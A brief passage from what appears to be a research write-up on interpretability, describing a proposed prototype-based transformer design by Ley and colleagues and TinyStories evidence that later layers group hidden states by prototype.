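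Ley and colleagues have proposed, but not yet built, a model that also has grounded prototypes inside the transformer's layers, so that people could trace which earlier prototypes activated the later ones. Their TinyStories results suggest that the last few layers could support this, since hidden states there already group by prototype.
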